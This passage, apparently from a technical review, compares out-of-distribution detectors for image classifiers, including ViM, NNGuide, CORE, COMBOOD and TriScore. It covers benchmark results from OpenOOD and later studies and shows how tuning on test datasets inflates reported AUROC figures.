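Here a high score means OOD. The constant $\alpha$ scales the virtual logit so that its average over the training images equals the average of the largest real logit. If the largest logit averages 4 and the residual averages 2, then $\alpha = 2$. An input with logits 4, 1 and 0 then gets a score of 0.11 if its residual is 1, and 0.87 if its residual is 3. A residual of 2, the training average, gives 0.48, so the score is not the probability that an input is OOD.

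Wang and colleagues show that this formula ranks inputs in the same order as $\alpha\|r\| + E$, where $E$ is the energy. ViM is therefore a weighted sum of a distance score and a confidence score. The weight only puts the two scores on a similar scale, regardless of how well either one detects OOD inputs.

Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, multiply the scores instead. Their rule, NNGuide, is

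$$S(x) = s(x)\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i \cos(f_i, f)$$

where $s(x)$ is the negative energy of the new input, $f$ is its feature vector, and $s_i$ and $f_i$ are the same quantities for a stored training image. The sum covers the $k$ stored images with the largest products $s_i \cos(f_i, f)$. By default, $k$ is 10 and the detector stores 1% of the training set. If an input has a negative energy of 10 and its neighbours have 12, a cosine of 0.9 gives a score of 108 and a cosine of 0.5 gives 60.

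Park and colleagues present NNGuide as a remedy for overconfidence far from the training data. They prove that the score can't be positive if the new feature vector is at least 90 degrees from every stored one. ResNet features are never negative, so two of these vectors can't be more than 90 degrees apart, and the guarantee rarely applies. The cosine also ignores vector length, like nearest-neighbour distance on normalised features. If an input's feature vector is unusually long but points in a familiar direction, the negative energy grows, which raises the NNGuide score and makes the input seem more familiar.

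The third rule is a standardised sum, which Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, build from two parts of the feature vector. If $w_c$ holds the output layer's weights for the predicted class $c$, the part of $f$ that lies along $w_c$ determines the logit of that class. The remainder is

$$r_c = f - \frac{f\cdot w_c}{\|w_c\|^2}\,w_c$$

For each class, the method stores the average direction $m_c$ of this remainder over the training images. The score is

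$$S(x) = \frac{-E(x)-\mu_E}{\sigma_E} + \frac{\cos(r_c, m_c)-\mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

where the means and standard deviations come from ID data. Suppose $w_c$ is (1, 0, 0) and the remainder for cats usually points along (0, 1, 0). Inputs with features (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4) both get a cat logit of 3, but their cosines are 1 and 0. The cosine plays the role of a distance score, since it falls as an input's features turn away from those of the training images.

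Yang and colleagues argue that the two parts fail almost independently because they are at right angles, but the geometry doesn't guarantee this. Quantities at right angles can still rise and fall together, as height and width can. The energy also depends on the logits of the other classes, which use the remainder as well. Their measurements are better evidence. On ID images, the correlation between the two scores was below 0.1 on three of five networks, 0.32 on another and 0.49 on the last. However, the sum improved most over the better of the two scores on the network with the highest correlation.

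Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, combine two distances:

$$S(x) = -\sqrt{n}\,\log d_{\text{NN}}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_M(x)^2 + \text{constant}$$

In COMBOOD's formula, $d_{\text{NN}}$ is the nearest-neighbour distance in the $n$-dimensional space of the last features. The Mahalanobis distance $d_M$ uses only the largest and smallest values that enter each activation layer. COMBOOD calls the rule semiparametric because only the Mahalanobis part assumes a Gaussian shape. It avoids choosing weights, but the formula still contains one, since the number of features determines how much the nearest-neighbour part counts. COMBOOD doesn't include a confidence score, so its results can't show whether adding distance improves one.

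### Gains on far-OOD images

NNGuide has the clearest with-and-without comparison. Park and colleagues tested four networks on ImageNet with five OOD collections: iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures and OpenImage-O, a hand-checked set of varied photographs. Yang and colleagues count all five as far-OOD, but Park and colleagues follow an earlier grouping in which two are near-OOD. Each cell gives the average AUROC and FPR95.

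| Network | Energy | Nearest neighbour | ViM | NNGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.908, 40% | 0.902, 43% | 0.930, 30% | 0.929, 28% |
| MobileNet | 0.689, 89% | 0.752, 74% | 0.736, 76% | 0.813, 66% |
| Vision Transformer | 0.890, 38% | 0.876, 54% | 0.910, 35% | 0.921, 34% |
| RegNet | 0.931, 25% | 0.920, 31% | 0.949, 21% | 0.959, 17% |

NNGuide beat both energy and nearest-neighbour distance on every network. Compared with the better of the two, it raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.06 and lowered the FPR95 by 4 to 12 points. The gain was much smaller on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, where the AUROC rose from 0.855 for energy to 0.864 and the FPR95 fell from 66% to 65%. Park and colleagues attributed the smaller gain to the network's weaker features and classifier.

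Simpler rules achieved part of the gain. On the ResNet-50, the plain sum and the plain product of energy and nearest-neighbour similarity each had an FPR95 of 34%. The maximum of the two scores gave exactly the same result as nearest neighbours alone, and the minimum exactly the same as energy alone. This happens when one score is always larger than the other, so these two tests are little evidence of how well the rules would combine scores that share a scale.

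ViM also beat energy on all four networks, but its gains depend heavily on the type of OOD image. In Yang and colleagues' tests with another ResNet-50, ViM lowered the FPR95 on textures from 58% to 15% but raised it on iNaturalist from 50% to 76%. The residual does not reflect which class an input resembles. Wang and colleagues suggest that this makes it weak on iNaturalist, where detection depends on fine differences between species. Their headline average AUROC for ViM, 0.909 against 0.866 for the best competing method, covers four OOD sets, one of which is textures.

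Yang and colleagues measured each part of CORE separately. The next table shows each network's average over eight OOD sets, which include both near-OOD and far-OOD sets. Swin is a transformer that processes an image in small windows.

| Network and training data | Energy AUROC | Residual direction AUROC | CORE AUROC | FPR95, energy to CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.753 | 0.821 | 77% to 73% |
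| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.772 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 82% to 73% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.820 | 0.843 | 0.867 | 68% to 51% |
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet | 0.793 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 61% to 62% |
| Swin, ImageNet | 0.840 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 45% to 37% |

The summed score had a higher AUROC than either of its parts on all five networks, but its FPR95 was slightly worse on the Vision Transformer. A developer who sets the threshold at a 95% true positive rate would therefore gain nothing from the higher AUROC on that network.

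### Near-OOD images

These averages combine near-OOD and far-OOD images, for which the results differ greatly. Yang and colleagues give results for each OOD set, so the two kinds can be averaged separately. For CIFAR-100, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a small version of ImageNet. For ImageNet, they are NINCO and SSB-Hard, a set of classes chosen for their similarity to ImageNet's.

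Yang and colleagues also count ImageNet-O as near-OOD, but the averages below leave it out. Its makers selected images that are hard for classifiers, which puts confidence scores at a disadvantage. On the ResNet-50, CORE raised the AUROC on ImageNet-O from 0.75 to 0.93. Including ImageNet-O would raise CORE's average near-OOD gain on that network from almost zero to 0.06.

Each cell shows the near-OOD AUROC, then the far-OOD AUROC. The Mahalanobis column shows a distance score used alone, computed on features divided by their length.

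| Network and training data | Energy | Mahalanobis | ViM | NNGuide | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.73 / 0.84 | 0.74 / 0.82 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.78 / 0.83 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.76 / 0.82 | 0.74 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.78 / 0.82 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.75 / 0.86 | 0.68 / 0.86 | 0.71 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.91 | 0.75 / 0.90 |
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet | 0.75 / 0.81 | 0.78 / 0.86 | 0.69 / 0.80 | 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.77 / 0.87 |
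| Swin, ImageNet | 0.82 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.90 | 0.84 / 0.91 | 0.83 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 |

Averaged over the five networks, the changes from energy alone are as follows.

| Score | Near-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis alone | −0.02 | +3 points | +0.04 | −5 points |
| ViM | −0.04 | +11 points | +0.02 | +2 points |
| NNGuide | 0.00 | +4 points | +0.03 | −3 points |
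| CORE | +0.01 | +2 points | +0.05 | −9 points |

Adding distance therefore helped mainly with far-OOD images, as the theory predicted. On near-OOD images, none of the three combinations lowered the average FPR95. CORE raised near-OOD AUROC by 0.02 and 0.05 on the two transformers but worsened both near-OOD measures on the two CIFAR-100 networks. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for very similar classes, such as those of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose features differ from the class average in much the same direction.

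The combinations also don't make a weak detector reliable. CORE did best on the Swin network, where it still accepted 33% of far-OOD images and 50% of near-OOD images at the usual threshold. On the ResNet-18, it accepted 70% and 83%.

The results also vary between networks of the same type. Park and colleagues found that NNGuide lowered the far-OOD FPR95 of a Vision Transformer from 38% to 34%, but NNGuide raised it from 57% to 71% on the Vision Transformer that Yang and colleagues used. A published gain may not hold for another set of trained weights, even with the same architecture and training classes.

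### Combining 28 existing scores

Each rule so far combines a pair of scores fixed in advance. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024) searched for the best combinations among 28 scores. Twenty-two are variants of six confidence scores, with or without adjusted activations. The other six, including nearest-neighbour distance, two Mahalanobis distances and ViM, use the features directly.

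They tried four ways of combining scores. The simplest is a majority vote, in which each score counts as a vote to accept or reject the input and a tie means rejection. The others estimate how unusual a set of scores is for an ID input. One of these uses copulas, functions that describe how several quantities vary together. For sets of more than two scores, the copula that worked best treats the scores as independent, and the best model for each score was a uniform distribution. This amounts to rescaling every score to between 0 and 1 and multiplying the results.

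The next table shows the sets of scores that a step-by-step search found for the copula method. GEN is a confidence score based on generalised entropy. The Gram score measures whether activations vary together as they did in training.

| Test | Best single score | Selected combination | AUROC, single to combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | nearest neighbour | nearest neighbour, energy | 0.907 to 0.907 |
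| CIFAR-10, far | Gram | nearest neighbour, Gram, ViM | 0.933 to 0.968 |
| CIFAR-100, near | GEN | entropy, GEN, relative Mahalanobis, ViM | 0.804 to 0.806 |
| CIFAR-100, far | Gram | nearest neighbour, Gram, ODIN with ReAct, relative Mahalanobis | 0.866 to 0.907 |
| ImageNet-200, near | entropy | nearest neighbour, entropy, maximum logit with ASH, ODIN with ASH | 0.838 to 0.851 |
| ImageNet-200, far | energy with SCALE | energy with ASH, GEN with ReAct, maximum logit with SCALE, ViM | 0.930 to 0.958 |

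Every selected set includes at least one score that uses the features. These scores fill 11 of the 21 places in the table, although they make up only six of the 28 candidates. This is good evidence that they contain information that confidence scores lack. However, the simplest combination of distance and confidence, nearest neighbours with energy on CIFAR-10, did no better than distance alone.

Novello and colleagues report that some scores are redundant but don't name them, though their results suggest some candidates. The energy and maximum-logit scores had AUROCs within 0.001 of each other on all six tests when used with SCALE, and the same was true with ASH. Combining the two scores in either case would probably add nothing new. They also found that combining more than four scores didn't improve the AUROC and sometimes lowered it.

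The gains were again larger on far-OOD images, with one exception. On near-OOD images for ImageNet-200, another search method found sets that reached 0.883, an improvement of 0.045. This method tested 1,000 random sets and estimated which scores appeared most often in the best ones.

These figures overstate what a developer could expect, because Novello and colleagues chose the sets using half of the images from each OOD collection and tested on the other half. They therefore tested the detector on the same kinds of OOD image they had used to select it. They also ran the searches with substitute images from other collections. With the copula method and the step-by-step search, the AUROC on far-OOD images then fell from 0.907 to 0.866 for CIFAR-100 and from 0.958 to 0.930 for ImageNet-200, in both cases no better than the best single score. Some other methods kept most of their improvement.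 Even in these searches, the researchers used real OOD images to make the final choice among the shortlisted sets, so the study doesn't show how large the gain would be without any.

### Is distance the active ingredient?

A combination may improve on energy only because it contains a better score. In the near-OOD and far-OOD averages above, Mahalanobis distance alone came within 0.02 of CORE on far-OOD images for four of the five networks. On those four, replacing confidence with distance would have worked nearly as well as combining them. On the ResNet-50, CORE was clearly better (0.90 against 0.86). The combination is also safer on near-OOD images, where distance alone lost 0.07 on both ResNets.

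COMBOOD shows how far two distances can get without any confidence score. Rajasekaran and colleagues reported the AUROC but not the FPR95.

| Training data | Kind of OOD image | Mahalanobis part | Nearest neighbour | COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.848 | 0.906 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.905 | 0.930 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.708 | 0.802 | 0.788 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.795 | 0.824 | 0.859 |
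| ImageNet | near | 0.628 | 0.808 | 0.814 |
| ImageNet | far | 0.882 | 0.980 | 0.984 |

Adding the Mahalanobis part made detection worse on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100. On far-OOD images, the average gain came from two of four datasets. The AUROC rose from 0.842 to 0.977 on house numbers and from 0.837 to 0.902 on textures, but it fell on handwritten digits and scenes. The drop on digits resembles the artificial example with a noisy second score, since the Mahalanobis part had an AUROC of only 0.60 there. The ImageNet rows aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because their near-OOD group includes iNaturalist and OpenImage-O and their far-OOD group includes handwritten digits.

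Yang and colleagues used a different selection of datasets and obtained a much higher far-OOD average for COMBOOD on CIFAR-100, an AUROC of 0.91. Most of the difference came from house numbers and two sets of scene photographs, on which the AUROC was about 0.98 or higher. On Places, which also contains scene photographs, it was 0.76, slightly below that of energy. The first two scene sets consist of resized images, so COMBOOD may have detected traces of the resizing in the early layers rather than the unfamiliar content.

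A different test is to combine several cues without measuring distance from the training data. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, do this with three scores:

- the energy, after subtracting each class's average logit
- a boundary score, which estimates how far the features would have to move before the predicted class lost its lead
- a consistency score, which compares the class probabilities for the original image, a mirrored copy and a slightly cropped copy

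The boundary score divides the top logit's margin over the next-highest logits by how fast that margin changes as the features move. If the margin is 3 and shrinks by 1.5 per unit of movement, the estimated distance to the boundary is 2. This distance is in feature space, but it measures how close the input is to another class rather than how far it is from the training images. TriScore standardises the three scores and gives more weight to any that is unusually high for a given input.

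On standard ImageNet tests, averaged over four networks and equally over near-OOD and far-OOD images, the AUROCs were as follows.

| Score | Uses features of the training data? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | no | 0.818 |
| TriScore | no | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | yes | 0.835 |
| ViM | yes | 0.854 |
| GEN | no | 0.862 |
| CADRef | yes | 0.871 |

TriScore improved on energy by less than 0.01. Gursoy and Mansard attribute its middling result to its lack of information about the training features, which ViM and CADRef use. CADRef compares an input's features with those of its predicted class. The ranking partly supports their explanation, but GEN, which uses only the class probabilities, did better than ViM. Information about the training features is therefore useful but not necessary, and a better confidence score can help more than adding a distance.

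TriScore's results conflict on whether combining its three parts helps. An equal-weight sum of all three reached an AUROC of 0.829, compared with 0.808 for its version of energy alone, 0.768 for the boundary score and 0.790 for consistency. But another table in the same paper lists 0.845 for the boundary score alone, which would beat the combination. On the ResNet-50, TriScore was worse than plain energy on both near-OOD images (0.750 against 0.759) and far-OOD images (0.850 against 0.895). Gursoy and Mansard's FPR figures aren't comparable with the others here, because they measure the share of ID images flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images.

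Adjusting the activations can also work as well as a combined score. On Yang and colleagues' ResNet-50, SCALE and CORE had the same average AUROC, 0.867, and almost the same FPR95 (52% for SCALE and 51% for CORE). But CORE works on more architectures. On the Vision Transformer, its average AUROC was 0.843, while SCALE's dropped to 0.710. Li and colleagues pointed out that neither approach can separate two inputs with identical features. Gains on one collection of OOD images may also disappear on another.

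Park and colleagues also tested NNGuide without the new input's own confidence, keeping only its similarity to stored training images, weighted by how confident the classifier is about those images. On the ResNet-50, this version had an FPR95 of 30%, compared with 44% for unweighted average similarity and 28% for the full rule. Most of NNGuide's gain over nearest neighbours therefore came from weighting the training images, and relatively little from the new input's confidence.

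### Storage, computation and weights

Yang and colleagues measured the cost of several rules for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The times exclude running the classifier itself.

| Score | Extra time per image | Stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | under 0.001 ms | none |
| CORE | under 0.001 ms | 8 MB |
| ViM | about 0.01 ms | 8 MB |
| NNGuide | 0.34 ms | 105 MB |

The figure for NNGuide assumes that the detector keeps the features of only 1% of the training images. Storing the features of all 1.28 million would take about 10 GB. COMBOOD needs a similar store for its nearest-neighbour part, as well as access to every activation layer. Storing features can also be a problem if the developer no longer has the training data or isn't allowed to keep it.

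TriScore doesn't need the feature store, but it runs the classifier on three versions of each image and calculates how the result changes with the features for each one. In a timing test on CIFAR-10, it took 65 seconds in total, compared with 27 for energy, 46 for ViM and 380 for nearest neighbours with the full training set.

The amount of stored data can affect accuracy as well as speed. In their main ImageNet tests, Yang and colleagues gave every method only 1% of the training images. Using all the images raised average AUROC on the Vision Transformer from 0.712 to 0.837 for COMBOOD and from 0.448 to 0.778 for nearest-neighbour distance. CORE changed by less than 0.01 on each of the three ImageNet networks, because it estimates only one direction per class. The main tests therefore make CORE's lead over these methods look larger than it would be with full data. With all the training images,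 the averages across the three networks were 0.879 for CORE, 0.863 for Mahalanobis distance on normalised features, 0.853 for COMBOOD, 0.845 for NNGuide and 0.838 for ViM. Energy, which needs no stored data, averaged 0.818.

Most of these rules have few settings. NNGuide requires choosing the number of neighbours and the share of the training set to use, and Park and colleagues found that its results were fairly stable with ten or more neighbours. ViM requires choosing the number of main directions to remove. CORE weights its two scores equally, and changing either weight to between 30% and 70% lowered the average AUROC by at most 0.008. Leaving out the standardisation lowered it by 0.028, because the energy then outweighed the cosine.

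## Large benchmarks and the effect of tuning on reported results

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduce one of the methods they compare. Researchers who propose a detector also choose the networks, the OOD datasets and often the settings of the competing detectors, and each choice can favour the new method. Independent comparisons are therefore better evidence on whether post-hoc detectors perform poorly.

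### Post-hoc detectors against retraining

*OpenOOD* put 35 methods into one code base and tested them with shared settings. Every method for CIFAR images used a ResNet-18, and every method for ImageNet used a ResNet-50. For each method with a setting to choose, it tried the five most common values and kept the one with the best AUROC on separate validation images. It concluded that post-hoc methods are "generally no worse than methods that require training".

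Each cell of the table gives the near-OOD AUROC, then the far-OOD AUROC.

| Method | Kind | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | post-hoc, confidence | 0.869 / 0.896 | 0.801 / 0.776 |
| Nearest neighbour | post-hoc, distance | 0.905 / 0.928 | 0.799 / 0.822 |
| ViM | post-hoc, combined | 0.880 / 0.927 | 0.749 / 0.824 |
| VOS | retraining with artificial outliers | 0.875 / 0.909 | 0.719 / 0.719 |
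| G-ODIN | retraining with a changed output layer | 0.890 / 0.958 | 0.764 / 0.860 |
| LogitNorm | retraining with a changed loss | 0.925 / 0.967 | 0.784 / 0.813 |

The benchmark includes eight methods that retrain the classifier for OOD detection without extra images. On near-OOD images, nearest-neighbour distance beat seven of them on CIFAR-10 and all eight on CIFAR-100. The plain softmax probability also beat all eight on CIFAR-100, but six of them beat it on CIFAR-10. The best of the eight were ahead on far-OOD images. Some general training techniques outside this group also did well. For example, an ensemble of several networks did about as well as nearest-neighbour distance on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.906, and better for CIFAR-100, with 0.827. The results are still good evidence against the claim that post-hoc detectors perform poorly compared with retraining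 for OOD detection, at least when the retraining uses no outliers.

The comparison with outlier exposure is much weaker. The developers used the Tiny ImageNet training set as outliers, which includes some familiar classes, and they acknowledged that most of the methods were not tuned for such data. The CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy was 51% with outlier exposure and 77% for the ordinary network, so something probably went wrong in training. Liu and colleagues' outlier fine-tuning, which cut the FPR95 to 3.3%, is a better guide to what that approach can do.

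The developers also ran each method only once and did not test any retraining methods on ImageNet. One result looks unreliable, because energy had an AUROC of 0.713 and the maximum logit 0.810 on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, and these two scores are usually almost identical on that dataset.

### Rankings that change with the data

Mahalanobis distance had the highest near-OOD AUROC of any post-hoc detector, 0.980, when the training data were handwritten digits. On CIFAR-100 its AUROC was 0.514, close to chance. A paper that tested only one of these datasets could have ranked it best or nearly worst, depending on which one it used.

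The choice of OOD images matters just as much. Both editions of the benchmark used a ResNet-50, but the first counted iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near-OOD for ImageNet. *OpenOOD v1.5* moved both to the far-OOD group and used SSB-Hard and NINCO as near-OOD. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) lists several results from the newer edition.

| Score | Near-OOD AUROC, 2022 edition | Near-OOD AUROC, 2023 edition |
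|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.693 | 0.760 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.808 | 0.711 |
| ViM | 0.799 | 0.721 |

The distance score was more than 0.11 higher than the softmax probability in the first edition and 0.05 lower in the second. The second edition split the ImageNet sets into near and far by how hard detectors found them, because ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes leave no obvious line between the two. Near-OOD images are therefore harder for ImageNet detectors partly by definition.

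Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues had reported the same instability in a 2021 workshop paper, *No True State-of-the-Art?*, in which no detector led across all pairs of ID and OOD datasets. *OpenOOD v1.5* confirmed this with nearly 40 methods and found "no single winner". It also tested full-spectrum detection, in which the ID images include known classes in a changed style, such as blurred photographs. A good detector should accept these images, but all the current approaches performed much worse on this test.

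### One architecture, 56 training recipes

Rankings also depend on how developers train the classifier. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tests 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. The networks differ mainly in their training recipe, which includes the loss, the length of training and any alterations to the images. The eight OOD sets include near-OOD and far-OOD photographs, small pictures of digits and clothing, and synthetic images.

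The average AUROC over all detectors and OOD sets ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 depending on the recipe. The table shows four of the 56 networks.

| Training recipe | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Strong adversarial training (on images altered to fool the network) | 54.6% | 0.71 |
| AugMix (mixes several altered versions of each image) | 77.6% | 0.90 |
| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | 78.6% | 0.80 |
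| TorchVision 2 (a modern recipe that includes CutMix) | 80.9% | 0.74 |

Krumpl and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers were better detectors, as earlier studies had suggested, but only up to 76.2% accuracy, the level of the original ResNet-50. Below that level, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38, and most of the networks had been adversarially trained. Above it, the correlation was −0.08, so accuracy barely predicted detection performance among good classifiers, although some of the most accurate networks did very badly.

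The modern training recipes shrink the features, many of them nearly to zero, which removes patterns that some detectors rely on, such as the large activations that ReAct clips. The next table gives the FPR95 on iNaturalist. MixUp is a recipe that blends pairs of training images and their labels.

| Training recipe | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31% | 17% |
| MixUp | 58% | 40% |
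| CutMix | 71% | 59% |
| TorchVision 2 | 78% | 89% |

ReAct was much better than the maximum logit on the original network and worse on the last one. Krumpl and colleagues also measured how much each factor contributed to the variation in AUROC. The kind of OOD image accounted for 34%, the particular pairing of network and detector for 21%, and the choice of detector alone for only 7%, so recommending a detector without considering the network is of limited use.

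### Confidence, distance and hybrid detectors compared

Krumpl and colleagues ranked the 21 detectors on each network and averaged the ranks. Even the best detector, SCALE, finished only about fifth on average (5.2), followed by the Gram score (6.5). NNGuide, ASH and fDBD, which measures distance to the classifier's decision boundary, also did well, while the plain softmax probability ranked near the bottom.

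They call SCALE, ASH and NNGuide "hybrid" because these detectors use both the features and the output layer, but only NNGuide combines confidence with distance from the training data. SCALE and ASH are confidence scores computed from adjusted activations, so the hybrid group's strong results are not evidence that adding distance helps.

SCALE's lead is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval (4.1 to 6.2) overlaps with that of the Gram score (5.8 to 7.2). The researchers also retuned SCALE's setting for each network using OOD validation images, while the Gram score and NNGuide had nothing to tune. SCALE and ReAct both performed at or near their best on the original ResNet-50, and much worse on some other networks. For a network with an unusual training recipe, Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest-neighbour distance, relative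 Mahalanobis distance and the Gram score. Four Vision Transformers showed the same pattern.

Lee and Kang provide an independent check, because their tests include two public versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in training recipe. Energy's average AUROC dropped from 0.836 on the older version to 0.525 on the newer one, and ReAct's dropped from 0.869 to 0.543. Nearest-neighbour distance barely changed (0.824 to 0.812), and Mahalanobis distance on normalised features improved (0.849 to 0.876). The confidence score GEN also barely changed (0.843 to 0.833), so not all confidence scores are so sensitive to the training recipe.

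Their averages are the most recent broad comparison on the benchmark's datasets. They cover 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 networks. Each cell gives the near-OOD AUROC, the far-OOD AUROC and the average FPR95.

| Score | Kind | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | confidence | 0.77 / 0.85 / 61% | 0.78 / 0.75 / 82% |
| Energy | confidence | 0.72 / 0.79 / 63% | 0.79 / 0.77 / 81% |
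| GEN | confidence | 0.80 / 0.90 / 53% | 0.79 / 0.77 / 81% |
| Nearest neighbour | distance | 0.76 / 0.90 / 57% | 0.78 / 0.80 / 76% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised features | distance | 0.80 / 0.92 / 46% | 0.75 / 0.81 / 73% |
| ViM | combined | 0.77 / 0.91 / 52% | 0.75 / 0.81 / 75% |

Lee and Kang tuned GEN, nearest neighbours and ViM on the test images themselves. They did not tune Mahalanobis distance this way, but it still did best on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the distance scores did better on far-OOD images and the confidence scores on near-OOD ones, as in the earlier sections. All of these detectors perform well above chance, but the best one accepts almost half of the OOD images on ImageNet and nearly three quarters on CIFAR-100.

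### Noisy labels and misclassified images

*A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) tested 20 detectors on classifiers whose training labels contained errors. According to Krumpl and colleagues' summary of the results, less accurate classifiers were also worse at detection, and this link came almost entirely from ID images that the classifier labelled correctly. One explanation was that detectors mainly separate correctly classified images from all others and confuse the classifier's mistakes with OOD images.

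Krumpl and colleagues tested that explanation on their 56 networks by computing the AUROC separately for correctly classified and misclassified ID images. The last column gives the AUROC for telling those two groups apart.

| Score | Correct ID against OOD | Misclassified ID against OOD | Correct against misclassified ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
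| Gram | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

The explanation fits the softmax probability well, nearest-neighbour distance only slightly, and the Gram score not at all. On the original ResNet-50, all 21 detectors separated misclassified ID images from OOD images better than chance, so none of them was merely detecting errors. The newer study also confirms that detection gets worse when training badly damages a classifier, but it doesn't support extending that link to classifiers that are already good.

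### How tuning inflates a result

Many detectors have settings that a developer must choose, and researchers have often chosen them using images that a developer would not have in practice. *OpenOOD v1.5* criticised earlier papers, including those that introduced ODIN and Mahalanobis distance, for tuning on samples from the test data. Che and colleagues' comparison showed that Mahalanobis distance can do much worse when tuned without such images.

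For tuning, *OpenOOD v1.5* sets aside OOD images from classes that don't appear in the OOD test data. It uses 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes for CIFAR, and 1,763 OpenImage-O images for ImageNet. Other papers use a weaker safeguard, splitting an OOD dataset in half to tune on one half and test on the other. This prevents a detector from succeeding by memorising images, but the detector may still learn to recognise the dataset.

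Suppose a detector uses two features, and ID photographs of cats and dogs average 0 on both, with a standard deviation of 1. Aeroplanes average 1.6 on the first feature and 1.2 on the second, while foxes average 1.6 and −1.2. The distributions are otherwise the same, and the features are uncorrelated. A high value on the first feature therefore indicates an unfamiliar image of either kind, and the second feature distinguishes aeroplanes from foxes.

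| Score | AUROC on new aeroplanes | AUROC on foxes |
|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Weighted sum fitted on aeroplanes | 0.92 | 0.65 |

The fitted score gives the second feature a positive weight because that helps with aeroplanes. A test on new aeroplane photographs shows an improvement of 0.05, but the same detector would do 0.22 worse on photographs of foxes.

### Holding out a whole dataset

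Lee and Kang measured this effect on real networks, using the same OOD collections as the benchmark. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Split the ID images in half, and do the same with each OOD dataset.
2. Fit a score on one half of the ID images and one half of an OOD dataset, for example textures. Test it on the other halves. This gives the reported AUROC.
3. Fit the same kind of score again with the same ID images, but replace the textures with images from all the other OOD datasets. Test it on the same images as before. This gives the held-out AUROC.
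4. Subtract the held-out AUROC from the reported one, and average the difference over all the OOD datasets. They call the result the inflation.

As a starting point, they introduced VarRatio, a distance score with no tuned settings. It compares the distance to the nearest class with how much the distances to all the classes vary. They then fitted increasingly flexible scores. One is a weighted sum of 13 quantities, eight describing where the input's features lie and five from the logits, so it combines distance with confidence. The most flexible scores use every feature of the network directly.

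| What the researchers fitted | ImageNet, reported | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| One constant, on a designated validation dataset | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| One constant, on the dataset used for testing | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| Weighted sum of 13 quantities | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
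| Small neural network on the same 13 | 0.934 | 0.898 | 0.876 | 0.798 |
| Weighted sum of all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, the weighted sum of 13 quantities appeared to improve on VarRatio by 0.030, but the gain on a new dataset was only 0.010. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 0.044 became a loss of 0.004. With all the features, about a quarter of the apparent gain remained on ImageNet and none on CIFAR-100, where the fitted score was 0.061 worse than the score with no fitting.

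If the detector used all the features, a developer who trusted the usual test would expect it to accept 5% of OOD images on ImageNet (the FPR95), but it would accept 35% of those from a new source. On CIFAR-100, the developer would expect 26%, but the actual figure would be 80%.

When the researchers chose a single constant on each benchmark's designated validation dataset, the average inflation in reported results was within 0.001 of zero on both benchmarks, and no ImageNet network's result moved by more than 0.003. Choosing the same constant on the dataset used for testing inflated results by 0.005 on ImageNet and 0.015 on CIFAR-100. The designated validation datasets, OpenImage-O and Tiny ImageNet, are also among the test sets, although the researchers kept the validation and test images separate.

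### Why some fits inflate more

Ordinary overfitting, in which a model has too many adjustable weights for its data, explains little of the effect. When Lee and Kang kept the same 13 quantities but increased the number of weights from 13 to about 540,000, the held-out AUROC fell by only 0.003.

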